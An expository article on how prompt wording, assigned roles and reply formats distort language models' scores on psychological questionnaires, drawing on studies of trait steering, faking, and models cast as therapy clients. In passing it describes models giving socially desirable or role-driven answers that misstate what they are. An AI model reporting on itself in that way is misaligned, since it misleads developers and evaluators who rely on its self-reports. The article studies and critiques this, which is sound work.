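# Prompt-Following Artefacts in Questionnaires Given to Language Models, and How to Control for Them

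## What a questionnaire score means when a language model answers

A psychological questionnaire is a set of short statements or questions that a respondent answers by choosing from fixed options. The answers add up to a score for a lasting trait, such as anxiety, extraversion or appetite for risk. Psychologists built these questionnaires for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models and often read the scores as descriptions of the models. The practice is widespread enough that Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) could analyse the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*.

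A model can score high on an anxiety questionnaire without having anything that resembles anxiety, because the prompt called for anxious answers, implied them, or allowed no other reply. Comparing this with the usual case, where a person answers, shows where such a score can go wrong.

### Scoring a questionnaire by hand

Each statement or question in a questionnaire is an *item*, and the ordered set of answer options is the *rating scale*. The lasting disposition behind the answers is the *trait*. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain collection of such items. In its sample questionnaire, people rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Some of its extraversion items, such as "Am the life of the party" and "Feel comfortable around people", are *forward-keyed*, meaning that agreement raises the score. Others,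 such as "Don't talk a lot" and "Keep in the background", are *reversed*, so agreement lowers it.

Before adding up the answers, the scorer flips those to reversed items. On a 1 to 5 scale, an answer x becomes 6 − x. Suppose someone answers the four items above with 4, 5, 2 and 1. The last two items are reversed, so their answers become 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 1 = 5. The total is 4 + 5 + 4 + 5 = 18, and the mean is 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5, a markedly extraverted score. The IPIP scoring rule gives only the total; dividing it by the number of items puts the result back on the 1 to 5 scale.

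The flip rests on an assumption that does not always hold even for people. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, discuss a person of average height, who can sensibly disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". After the flip, the two answers look contradictory.

Four invented respondents show what the arithmetic can and cannot reveal.

| Respondent | Life of the party (forward) | Comfortable around people (forward) | Don't talk a lot (reversed) | Keep in the background (reversed) | Mean after the flip |
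|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person above | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Answers 5 to everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Answers 3 to everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Plays an extravert on request | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |

The four items form a *balanced scale*, with as many reversed items as forward-keyed ones, so the habit of answering 5 cancels out. The same habit would score 5.0 on the two forward-keyed items alone. The respondent who plays a part scores 5.0 on the full scale. The reversed items don't prevent this, because anyone who understands the part will also answer them to fit it.

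Psychologists judge a scale by more than its arithmetic. *Internal consistency* is how strongly its items vary together across respondents, and the usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items, after the flip:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out far more than the single items do, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. A high alpha does not guarantee *validity*, the degree to which a score reflects what its users take it to measure. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models in particular do, such as refusing harmless requests. The five resulting scales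 all had an alpha of at least 0.93, but the models' scores correlated on average only 0.09 with human ratings of how the same models behaved, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

### What changes when a model answers

A person exists independently of the questionnaire they fill in. A language model, by contrast, receives a single text, the prompt, and calculates from it which words are likely to come next. The prompt contains the instructions, the items and the answer options, and in many studies also a description of who the respondent is supposed to be. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth* that the prompt, together with the model's internal parameters, is therefore both the measuring instrument and the respondent. Nothing inside the model separates the words that convey the trait from those that only set up the test.

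IPIP lets its users choose the order of the items and whether to offer three, five or seven options, because these choices generally matter little to the results when people answer. Researchers can't assume the same for language models. Schwager and colleagues found that in 13 small open models, rewriting the task instruction or swapping the symbols that stand for the options usually changed the answers more than paraphrasing the items did.

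When researchers put all the items into one conversation, the model produces each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. It may then keep answering as the same character, which makes the items agree with one another and raises Cronbach's alpha. Many studies avoid this by presenting each item in a fresh conversation.

Training adds a further difference. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then use *post-training* to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training rewards replies that follow the prompt's instructions, including those about format, and is part of the reason models tend to answer with a single number. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which a base model gave usable answers about 5% of the time with the message format that assistants use, and about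 50% of the time when it had to continue a plain text.

The same researchers compared 67 models before and after post-training. Agreement with items about warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning rose in 62 of them, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Post-training therefore affects what a model says about itself, separately from how readily it describes itself. The ranking of models on these items stayed largely the same when the wording was completely changed, so the self-description is a fairly steady product of training rather than an artefact of the prompt, whether or not it accurately describes anything inside the model.

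### Three ways of complying with a prompt

A *prompt-following artefact* is the part of a score that comes from the model complying with the prompt's format, wording, role or request, and that changes when the question is asked in another, equally valid way. Schwager and colleagues use a related term, "prompt artifact", for any shift in the answers between prompts that mean the same thing, whatever the cause. They show that the shift occurs, but offer compliance only as a possible explanation for it.

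In the simplest case, the model follows an explicit request. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this "instruction contamination" and gives the example of asking a model how a highly conscientious person would organise their week. A careful, orderly answer shows that the model can describe conscientiousness on request, but not how orderly the model is when nobody has mentioned the subject. An instruction to be candid about one's flaws doesn't name a trait as openly, but it also indicates which answers the researcher expects.

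A prompt can also assign a role and leave the model to infer the matching answers. For example, researchers have cast models as therapy patients before giving them questionnaires about distress. The *prompt framing* is the role, relationship or point of view from which the prompt asks the model to answer. "Answer as yourself" and "answer as a typical person" are both framings. Whether role-following counts as an error depends on what the score is for. A political scientist who asks a model to answer as a retired farmer wants the role to drive the answers, but the same answers become an artefact if someone reports them as the model's own opinions.

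The reply format also affects what a score means, because a model told to answer with a single number from 1 to 5 does so even when the statement does not apply to it. Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the item "You regularly make new friends", with a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree) and an instruction to return only the number. ChatGPT returned 4, which would suggest slight introversion if a person had answered. But ChatGPT does not make friends, and the instruction ruled out replying that the item did not apply.

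These forms often occur together. A researcher can separate them by changing one thing at a time, such as dropping the request, assigning another role or none, or allowing a free reply. If the score changes and the new prompt is as reasonable as the old one, at least part of the score is due to the prompt.

### Errors that may not come from compliance

*Directional bias* is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or toward one label, regardless of what the item says. When the preferred end is agreement, it is called *acquiescence*. In one sense this is the opposite of following the prompt, which asked for a reply to the statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, and five of the models returned the same number for every item.

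A habit of giving the same answer to every item can look like a well-measured trait. If three models answer four forward-keyed items on a 1-to-5 scale, one with all 2s, one with all 3s and one with all 4s, each item has a variance of 1. The totals are 8, 12 and 16, with a variance of 16, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/16) = 1, the highest possible value. If two of the items are reversed and the models give the same answers, all three totals become 12 after reverse-scoring, and alpha is undefined because the totals have zero variance. Meyer and colleagues express this in an equation where only the trait, not the bias, changes sign on reversed items.

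*Social desirability* is the tendency to give the answer that people approve of. Respondents have to recognise the approved answer from the item's content, so reversed items do not expose this tendency. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) documents socially desirable profiles in which models score high on benevolence and agreeableness and low on power-seeking and neuroticism, in line with what developers train them to be.

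It is unclear how far either habit comes from instruction-following, though there is some evidence of a link for social desirability. The same study found signs that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, strengthens a model's answers on a value when the item makes that value easy to recognise. The tuned model may be inferring which answer is wanted and giving it, or it may just understand the items better.

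Directional bias seems harder to attribute to post-training. Training models to please users should push them toward agreement, but Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones. They conclude that known effects of post-training do not readily explain the bias. However, all 56 of their models had been through post-training, so the study has no base models for comparison, and different developers' training could conceivably push in different directions. For now, it seems safer to treat directional bias and social desirability as separate sources of error and to test for each.

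### Who relies on the scores

Lin argues that stronger claims need more evidence. A model that sorts survey comments into categories needs to agree with human coders. To claim that a model *has* a disposition, researchers need to repeat the runs, try equivalent wordings, and show that the scores relate to other measures as they should.

Personality profiles make claims of the second kind. Developers try to give their models a certain character and users rely on it, so a false profile may lead a developer to correct a trait that the model never shows in use. Errors matter more in safety assessment, where evaluators use questionnaires and choice tasks to judge how likely a model is to take risks. A model that looks cautious only because it favours low numbers could be given control over money or equipment that its conduct does not justify.

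Self-ratings already serve as evidence in the debate on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model, includes self-rated sentiment from automated interviews in its welfare assessment. The ratings were among the highest and most consistent of any model the company had evaluated. The most common concern in the model's answers was whether its self-reports could be trusted.

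A false score could lead people to miss distress, if there is any, or to spend money and sympathy on reported distress that a prompt produced. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that a company that relies on self-reports may end up optimising the reports themselves.

Asking can also interfere with the measurement. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked four emotional states in eight models with probes, which are readings taken from a model's internal activity. Asking a model to rate one of these states shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of its previous reply shifted it just as much. The model's rating then followed the reading taken after the question far better than the one taken before it, but a welfare assessor would want the earlier reading.

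Researchers also use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, where a false score becomes a false claim about a human population. In pilot runs for *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of such stand-ins, several models settled on the middle option, 3 out of 5, unless the prompt told them not to give socially desirable answers. Settling on 3 shrinks the differences between simulated people and weakens the correlations between items. A researcher who used only the prompt without that instruction would have concluded that the public had no strong views. Adding the instruction changed the answers, but it is unclear how much of the new pattern the instruction itself produced.

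### Pikuliak's warning

Most of these worries appear in Pikuliak's letter of September 2024, an early and blunt statement of the problem. Pikuliak objects to five assumptions: that survey answers represent behaviour elsewhere, that models can introspect and report truthfully, that they hold consistent opinions, that questionnaires written for people will detect non-human ways of answering, and that models share the social setting for which the questions were written. Pikuliak borrows the term *demand characteristics* from experimental psychology to dispute the second assumption, arguing that models produce the answer that seems appropriate to the prompt.

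The letter's most useful comparison is with a respondent that ignores the questions. Durmus and colleagues had compared the answers of Anthropic's model Claude with opinion polls from many countries and concluded that Claude's views were closest to those of Western and South American populations. Pikuliak scored an imaginary model that gives every option the same probability. Its average similarity to the national polls was 0.664, against 0.659 for Claude, and it matched the polls more closely than Claude did in 53.8% of the countries. Another study had placed models on the Political Compass, an internet quiz with 62 questions. Pikuliak generated 1,000 sets of random answers to the quiz and found the uncertainty around a single result so wide that it often covered all four political quadrants.

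Neither comparison proves that the models were guessing, as Pikuliak acknowledges. Claude's similarity scores did not vary with the number of answer options, whereas a guesser's would have. But the comparisons do show that readers could not tell from the published figures whether a model had a political outlook. The models are also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

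A third test in the letter works much like a reversed item. In StereoSet, a collection of sentence pairs, a model counts as biased if it gives "soft" a higher probability than "determined" in a sentence that compares girls with boys. Pikuliak swapped "girls" and "boys". One model, RoBERTa, had scores before and after the swap that correlated at 0.95, so it favoured much the same words whichever group the sentence described. Part of this preference came from how common the words were.

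Pikuliak feared a replication crisis, in which many findings would hold only under the exact conditions that produced them. The letter recommends that researchers who use questionnaires vary the scenarios and prompts, report how consistent the answers are, and include control items and baselines that could prove the interpretation wrong.

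## Scores that follow an explicit instruction

The most direct way to get an extreme score is to put the trait in the prompt. Models change their answers a lot when a prompt describes an anxious person or names a number to aim for. A respondent with no traits that only followed the prompt would change its answers in the same way, so this change does not prove that a human questionnaire works on language models, although some researchers take it as proof.

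### Turning a trait up and down

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues published an early large study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They wrote prompts that set one of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) to one of nine levels. Each prompt described the respondent with adjectives that mark the trait, such as "silent" or "talkative" for extraversion, graded with words like "a bit", "very" and "extremely". The models then rated the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, a personality inventory, one item at a time.

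The scores followed the prompts closely. In 11 of the 12 models, the rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score averaged at least 0.80. The median score could move by at most 4 points, from 1 at the lowest setting to 5 at the highest. On average, it moved by 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, and by 0.78 for the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder, but a trait's score still moved by at least 2.5 points on average for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o.

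*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to mental illness. It used the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 statements that people mark true or false, and scored 15 of its scales, including Anxiety, Depression and Anger. Each prompt opened with one of 100 short biographies, such as that of a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising. The prompt then added a description written for one scale, at one of three strengths. The strong description for Depression begins "I feel like I have severe depression", the weak one mentions a mild case, and the negative one portrays someone always in a good mood. Each model produced 4,500 sets of scores, one for each combination of scale, strength and biography.

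The MindShift prompt is a first-person text that ends just before the word "true" or "false". It does not order the model to do anything, and a model can complete it correctly by keeping the text coherent. In this section, "obedience" includes that case.

In the large instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2 and Llama-3, a strong description raised the score on its own scale in 98 to 100% of cases, and a negative description lowered it in 95 to 97%. Accuracy was about 2% lower in smaller models and about 4% lower in versions without instruction tuning. A stricter measure also counts whether the weak description raises the score and whether the strong one raises it further. On that measure, models scored from 55% (Falcon 7B Instruct) to 91%.

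*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola et al., 2026) compares an explicit instruction with a situation that only hints at the wanted answers. Seven models responded to about 1,000 everyday scenarios for each of three traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. When the prompt presented the model as a candidate for a leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees, most models scored somewhat higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism than they did under a neutral prompt. Another version replaced the sentence about how the answers would be evaluated with an instruction to project "a ruthless strategic profile", and most models' scores on the same two traits rose by more than 70 percentage points.

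GPT-4.1 was less compliant, giving no usable answer to 37% to 61% of the items, mainly under the prompt to feign severe impairment before a court. But the answers it did give shifted as strongly as almost any other model's, so a researcher who reported only the score would miss the refusals.

### Does movement make a test valid?

Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude from the score shifts they observed, together with other checks, that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. They reason that a scale measures what it should if a description of the trait moves the score in the expected direction.

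A simplified equation shows what is missing. Suppose a model's score on a scale is

S = aT + bD + e

where T is whatever level of the trait the model has without any description, D is the level that the description calls for, and e is noise. MindShift compares the same biography with and without the added description. Subtracting one score from the other leaves b times the change in D, plus noise, and T drops out. The experiment therefore estimates b, the pull of the description. Whether the scale measures a trait of the model depends on a. A model that only obeys has a = 0 and a large b, and it would pass the MindShift test with a perfect mark.

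Under Lin's stricter definition, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. In MindShift, the known cause of the change in scores is the instruction in the prompt.

The shifts are still informative. The Depression scale can be useful for a model only if a description of severe depression changes the model's score. MindShift's other stated purpose is to measure how well a model takes on a role, and b is the right quantity for that.

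A defender could also reasonably argue that the description creates the trait for as long as the prompt lasts, and that the MMPI then correctly measures the resulting character. The score would then describe that character, not the model.

Psychologists draw the opposite conclusion when people do the same thing, treating it as a threat to validity. Popa and colleagues review research in which people readily understood requests to look good or bad on a questionnaire and adapted their answers. A job applicant who can fake conscientiousness knows what the items are about, but that isn't evidence that their honest answers would be accurate.

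Papers disagree about whether these scores show a valid personality. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, attributes a psychometrically valid "synthetic personality" to advanced models, but notes that prompts steer it easily, unlike stable human dispositions. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) accepts that trait scores are steerable and measurable but warns against treating them as evidence of a validly measured personality, partly because equivalent prompts and reordered options give different scores.

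### What the MMPI's own checks can catch

The MMPI-2 contains scales that test how a person answered, and MindShift uses two of them. Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) counts conflicting answers to pairs of statements with similar or opposite content. True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) uses pairs of opposite statements to find respondents who mark nearly everything true or nearly everything false.

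Both produce T-scores, on which 50 is the average of a comparison group and every 10 points is one standard deviation. A VRIN score of 80 is a common cut-off for people. For example, *Pain management program outcomes in veterans with chronic pain* excluded the MMPI-2 results of 16 participants who reached 80 on VRIN or 100 on a scale of rarely reported symptoms.

These checks are also useful for language models. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because of its TRIN score, as it answered "true" 96% of the time. They considered results from models with a VRIN above 80 untrustworthy, and found that internal consistency began to fall above 60. For models with a VRIN below 80, Cronbach's alpha was mostly around 0.8, similar to the values for people.

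VRIN and TRIN detect respondents that ignore the statements. If a model reads each statement and answers as the described patient would, few pairs of its answers conflict, so its VRIN score will be low and its alpha will be high.

The MMPI-2 has other scales for detecting exaggerated illness, and *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* lists Infrequency (F) among them. MindShift includes F, but its results tables give F scores only for biographies without an added description. F scores under strong descriptions could show whether the models portray a believable patient or a caricature, but not whether anyone is really ill. Someone who fakes illness well avoids exaggerating, and *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration* notes that people with many physical symptoms can also score high on the over-reporting scales.

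### Hitting a stated score

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, told models which score to produce instead of giving them a description and leaving them to work out which answers fit. Each prompt contained one item, the trait it measures, the answer options and a target score. The model had to pick the option that produces the target, reversing the scoring where necessary. The researchers tested 21 models on four questionnaires, about personality, values, moral foundations and dark traits, using the lowest, middle and highest scores as targets for each item.

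They measured success by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the target and the score that the chosen option earns:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |target − achieved score|

A model's mean absolute error (MAE) can be compared with that of two respondents that ignore the target. On a 1 to 5 scale with targets of 1, 3 and 5, a respondent that always chooses the middle option has errors of 2, 0 and 2, so its MAE is 1.33. A respondent that chooses at random has an MAE of 1.73 on average.

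On the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, the 21 models had an average error of 0.345. All three GPT-5 models and two Qwen3 models had an error of 0.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest error, 1.09, which is not far from what a model would get by always choosing the middle option. Across all four questionnaires, the average error was 0.44, with GPT-5 at 0.11 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.45.

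A model that matches its instructed target with zero error also answers every reversed item to fit that target. A balanced scale therefore doesn't control for this, just as it doesn't control for a respondent who plays an extravert.

Han and colleagues present target matching as one sign that models have learned these questionnaires in training and can adjust their answers strategically. But the prompt supplied everything the model needed, so a model could succeed by reasoning about an item it had never seen. The experiment also doesn't show whether any model aims for a particular score when nobody asks it to.

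### Better measurement or better compliance?

Serapio-García and colleagues found that personality questionnaires worked better on larger and instruction-tuned models. For Flan-PaLM 62B, the average reliability figures, including alpha, were in the mid to high 0.90s. For PaLM 62B, which was not instruction-tuned, alpha ran from −0.55 to 0.67. A negative alpha means that a scale's items tend to be negatively correlated. They also compared scores on the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory, which should agree if both measure the same traits. The average correlation between the two was 0.05 for PaLM 62B and 0.87 for Flan-PaLM 62B. Among the Flan-PaLM models, the correlation rose with size, from 0.69 at 8 billion parameters to 0.90 at 540 billion.

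Calculating alpha requires many respondents, so the researchers created 1,250 from each model by combining 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options. The biographies contained everyday facts, such as a favourite food or a mother's job, and every prompt told the model to "respond in a way that matches this description".

Alpha was therefore high when a change of prompt moved all the items of a trait together. A model that ignored the biographies and had a perfectly steady personality of its own would give almost the same answers 1,250 times, so its totals would hardly vary and its alpha would be low or undefined. This design rewards a model for responding to the prompt and would penalise the stability that people usually mean by personality.

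Serapio-García and colleagues allow for part of this. They call what they measure "synthetic" personality and suggest that the mechanisms behind instruction-following and language understanding also help models emulate traits. These two abilities are hard to separate. A tuned model may give more consistent answers because it is better at playing the person in the biography or at understanding the items.

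*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* offers some evidence on this. It finds that tuning strengthens answers when an item's value is easy to recognise. Before and after tuning, four models answered the PVQ-40, a questionnaire about values, and a reworded version that made the values less obvious. With tuning, the share of variation in answers explained by the target value rose from 0.417 to 0.613 on the original items but stayed about the same on the reworded ones (0.453 before and 0.447 after).

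If tuning had simply improved the models' understanding, results should have improved on both versions. The reworded items don't seem to have been worse, since the untuned models' answers sorted by value about as well on them as on the originals. This suggests the tuned models were giving the answers that the items visibly called for. But the comparison rests on four pairs of models (p = 0.0625), and there was no consistent pattern of this kind on the Big Five Inventory.

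MindShift's results fit the same interpretation. Of the 11 models tested both with and without instruction tuning, eight had scores that shifted more in response to the descriptions after tuning. In Llama-3.1 70B, the total shift across the 15 scales roughly tripled. Better comprehension could also explain some of this increase, so tuning probably improves both compliance and comprehension. The rise in reliability therefore doesn't by itself show that the questionnaires measure a trait better.

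### From one questionnaire to the next

Agreement between questionnaires can also arise because a model infers one set of answers from another. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) studied this in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, using 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mood, personality and loneliness. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire into the prompt as a profile, and the model answered the items of the other six, one at a time. The prompt told it to answer as that student would and to stay consistent with the profile. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned.

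They then compared the correlations among 16 subscales in the students' answers with those in the models' answers. The larger models reproduced the human pattern well but exaggerated it. A slope of 1 would mean that the models' correlations were as spread out as the students'. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest tuned Qwen model and 1.53 for the largest, so two correlations that differ by 0.20 among the students differ by about 0.31 in the largest model. Correcting the human figures for measurement error reduced the slopes of the models with at least 7 billion parameters to between 1.19 and 1.39, still above 1.

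The researchers looked for this structure inside the models by comparing internal activity under profiles with the highest and lowest possible answers on each subscale. The difference gives a direction in the model's activity for that subscale. In Qwen 14B Instruct, the similarities among the 16 directions matched the human correlations fairly well (r = 0.66). In the untuned version, the correlation was 0.13, and no untuned model exceeded 0.14.

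The researchers also trained a regression to predict scores on the unseen questionnaires from the model's activity just before it answered. In Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of the 96 predictions were statistically significant, so the activity already contained information about the next questionnaire, but it is unclear whether the model used it. Strengthening the directions in Llama 8B Instruct changed its answers in a pattern somewhat like the human one in one run (r = 0.28, p = 0.009), but not clearly in another (r = 0.14, p = 0.216). Untuned Qwen 14B also exaggerated the correlations, with a slope of 1.28, despite showing little of the internal structure. Hsu and colleagues say their results do not identify a causal path from the directions to the answers.

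The models' written output matters more than the internal findings for judging validity. Psychologists check a new questionnaire partly by whether it correlates with others as theory predicts. For example, extraverts should report more positive moods. Serapio-García and colleagues used 11 additional tests for such checks, and most of the larger tuned models did well. But Hsu and colleagues' models produced human-like correlations from somebody else's profile. A model can pass these checks by reproducing how traits correlate in people, without having any of the traits. Correlations stronger than those found in people are a reason for suspicion.

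### Telling obedience from a trait

Researchers can separate obedience from a trait only when the two predict different scores. One option is to give several models the same two descriptions, one high and one low on the trait. In the equation above, the difference between a model's two scores depends on b, how strongly it follows descriptions. If the descriptions are equally strong, the average of the two scores depends on aT, the part that comes from the model. A model that follows descriptions weakly scores lower than the others under the high description and higher under the low one. If a model scores higher than the others under both, part of its score comes from the model itself.

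MindShift's strong and negative descriptions would allow a rough version of this calculation. Milder descriptions would be better, because strong ones push scores to the end of the scale, where differences between models disappear. The items would also need to be balanced, since a tendency to agree with items raises both scores.

Researchers can also change the supposed trait without mentioning it. Martorell and Bianchi did something close to this. They left the conversation unchanged and strengthened or weakened a direction in the model's internal activity associated with a state such as happiness. Self-ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points on a 0 to 9 scale, depending on the state. This is better evidence than a shift after a description, because the conversation contained no instruction to change the answer.

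However, the researchers found those directions by telling the models to adopt one state or its opposite, so the directions may partly represent playing a role. The ratings were also not specific to a single state. Only 9 of the 32 combinations had a rating that was more closely related to the reading for its own state than to the readings for the other three.

Observing a model's behaviour outside the questionnaire can help show whether its scores reflect more than the instruction, provided the instruction is absent from the other task. Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts, and the personality that software detected in the posts correlated 0.67 on average with the questionnaire scores. But the same trait descriptions shaped both the posts and the scores, so a model that was only following instructions would produce the same agreement. A more convincing test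 would score the model without any trait description and then observe it in a task whose prompt gives no hint of the trait.

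## Scores that follow the role or relationship set by the prompt

A prompt can raise a score without naming a trait or a target. If it casts the model as a patient or a job applicant, the role suggests how such a respondent would answer. This influence is harder to notice than an explicit instruction because it comes from the surrounding conversation and the questionnaire is unchanged.

### Language models as therapy clients

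In *When AI Takes the Couch* (December 2025), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They added controlled experiments to the study in July 2026.

In the first stage, the researchers told each model that it was the client and they were the therapist. They asked it questions written for human therapists to use with clients, about early years, failures, fears and self-criticism, and kept reassuring it that it could trust them. Grok and Gemini answered with long stories of hardship. Gemini compared its pretraining to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and its training on human feedback to life with strict parents. In the second stage, each model stayed in the client role and filled in about 20 questionnaires on subjects including anxiety, depression, autism and shame.

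One of these was the GAD-7, a screening test for generalised anxiety disorder. It lists seven problems, such as "Feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge" and "Trouble relaxing", and asks how often each has bothered the respondent over the last two weeks. Answers run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total ranges from 0 to 21. Scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety in people.

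The researchers gave each questionnaire both with one item per message and with all items in a single message. The table shows each model's results at its most capable setting on the GAD-7, the Penn State Worry Questionnaire and an inventory of trauma-related shame.

| Model | GAD-7 (0–21), one item at a time | GAD-7, all at once | Worry (16–80), one item at a time | Worry, all at once | Shame (0–72), one item at a time | Shame, all at once |
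|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 | 80 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 27 | 16 | 47 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 66 |

ChatGPT's worry score went from the highest possible to the lowest possible on the same items. Grok's score on a questionnaire about mystical experiences went from 150 out of 150 to 0. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored high in both formats, reaching the maximum on worry in one and on shame in the other.

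Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a questionnaire when they were given all of it at once, and then gave symptom-free answers. The format may also have weakened the role, since a single question about worry could be the therapist's next question, whereas a numbered list of 16 statements looks like a test. The scores above are single results with no measure of spread, and they varied with the product setting. ChatGPT in its instant mode, for example, scored 0 on the GAD-7 in both formats. The paper's commentary sometimes attributes ChatGPT's high scores to the single-message format, but its table lists them under one item at a time, as reported above.

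### Four interviewer styles

The July experiment on the GAD-7 is more informative, because it kept the questionnaire and its format fixed and changed the conversation before it. It had 100 sessions, 25 for each of four interviewer styles, spread evenly over five versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In each session, the model answered 13 open questions, did two unrelated tasks, and then answered the seven GAD-7 items one at a time. At the end, the interviewer asked whether the model had recognised the test.

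The researchers also counted emotional themes in the open answers, such as shame and fear of replacement, and structural themes, such as training and built-in limits.

| Interviewer style | Position given to the model | Mean GAD-7 | Moderate or severe | Emotional themes per answer | Structural themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Therapy client | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapy | Therapy client | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
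| Neutral | Respondent in a structured interview | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Boundary-setting | Interviewee, invited to deny having feelings | 0.00 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

A mean of 0.04 over 25 sessions is a total of one point, so in the neutral condition the models gave 174 answers of "not at all" and one of "several days". In the boundary-setting condition, the models scored zero on every item in 24 sessions and declined all seven items in the other. The researchers rightly left that session out of the mean instead of counting it as a zero.

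Khadangi and colleagues describe the four conditions as differences in "relational stance", but the prompts differ in more than warmth. The two styles with high scores are the only two whose prompts say "You are the client". The cognitive therapy prompt produced the highest scores, though it is not especially warm. After each of the 13 answers, it had the model find a part that sounded like a "global negative belief" and rephrase it in a more balanced way. When the GAD-7 began, the conversation already contained a long series of negative beliefs that the interviewer had asked for.

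Another experiment in the study varied the therapy frame and the therapist's warmth separately. The therapy frame increased the number of themes in the open answers by half a standard deviation. Warmth reduced it by 0.27 standard deviations, with an interval that just included zero. These results suggest that the client role matters more than the therapist's friendliness. But the experiment did not include the GAD-7, so nobody has yet measured how much of the 13-point difference comes from the therapy frame and how much from warmth.

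The zeros can't be taken as the models' true scores. The boundary-setting prompt told the model to say so if presenting itself as having feelings or symptoms would be misleading, and then to describe its functional constraints without diagnostic language. A model that answers with all zeros complies with that prompt, just as a model that scores 13 complies with the role of a client. The neutral prompt gives less of a hint, but it still casts the model as a respondent under its product name. A model in a new conversation has no previous two weeks to report on, and "not at all" is the closest option to "does not apply".

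The models named the GAD-7 correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognition of the test can't explain the difference between the styles. They were asked to name it after the last item, however, so their answers don't show when they recognised it.

### Why reversed items would not expose the role

The GAD-7 has no reversed items, so a model that always picked the highest number would score 21. Such a habit is unlikely to explain the high scores in the warm condition, because the same models chose the lowest number on the same items in the neutral condition.

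Adding reversed items would not have lowered the clients' scores either, because a model playing an anxious client would also answer those items to fit the part.

The worry questionnaire allows a check. It has 16 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (not at all typical of me) to 5 (very typical of me). UBC Sauder's *Penn State Worry Questionnaire (PSWQ)*, a reference page, gives "My worries overwhelm me" as an example of a forward-keyed item. A reversed example describes someone who stays unworried when there is too little time to get everything done. Five of the 16 items are reversed. A respondent that gives the same answer c to everything therefore scores

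11c + 5(6 − c) = 6c + 30

A respondent that always answers 1 scores 36, and one that always answers 5 scores 60. No constant answer can produce a score outside that range. ChatGPT's score of 80 required a 5 on all eleven forward-keyed items and a 1 on all five reversed ones, and its score of 16 required the opposite. In both formats, the model must have read the statements and answered them consistently, first as an extreme worrier and then as somebody who never worries.

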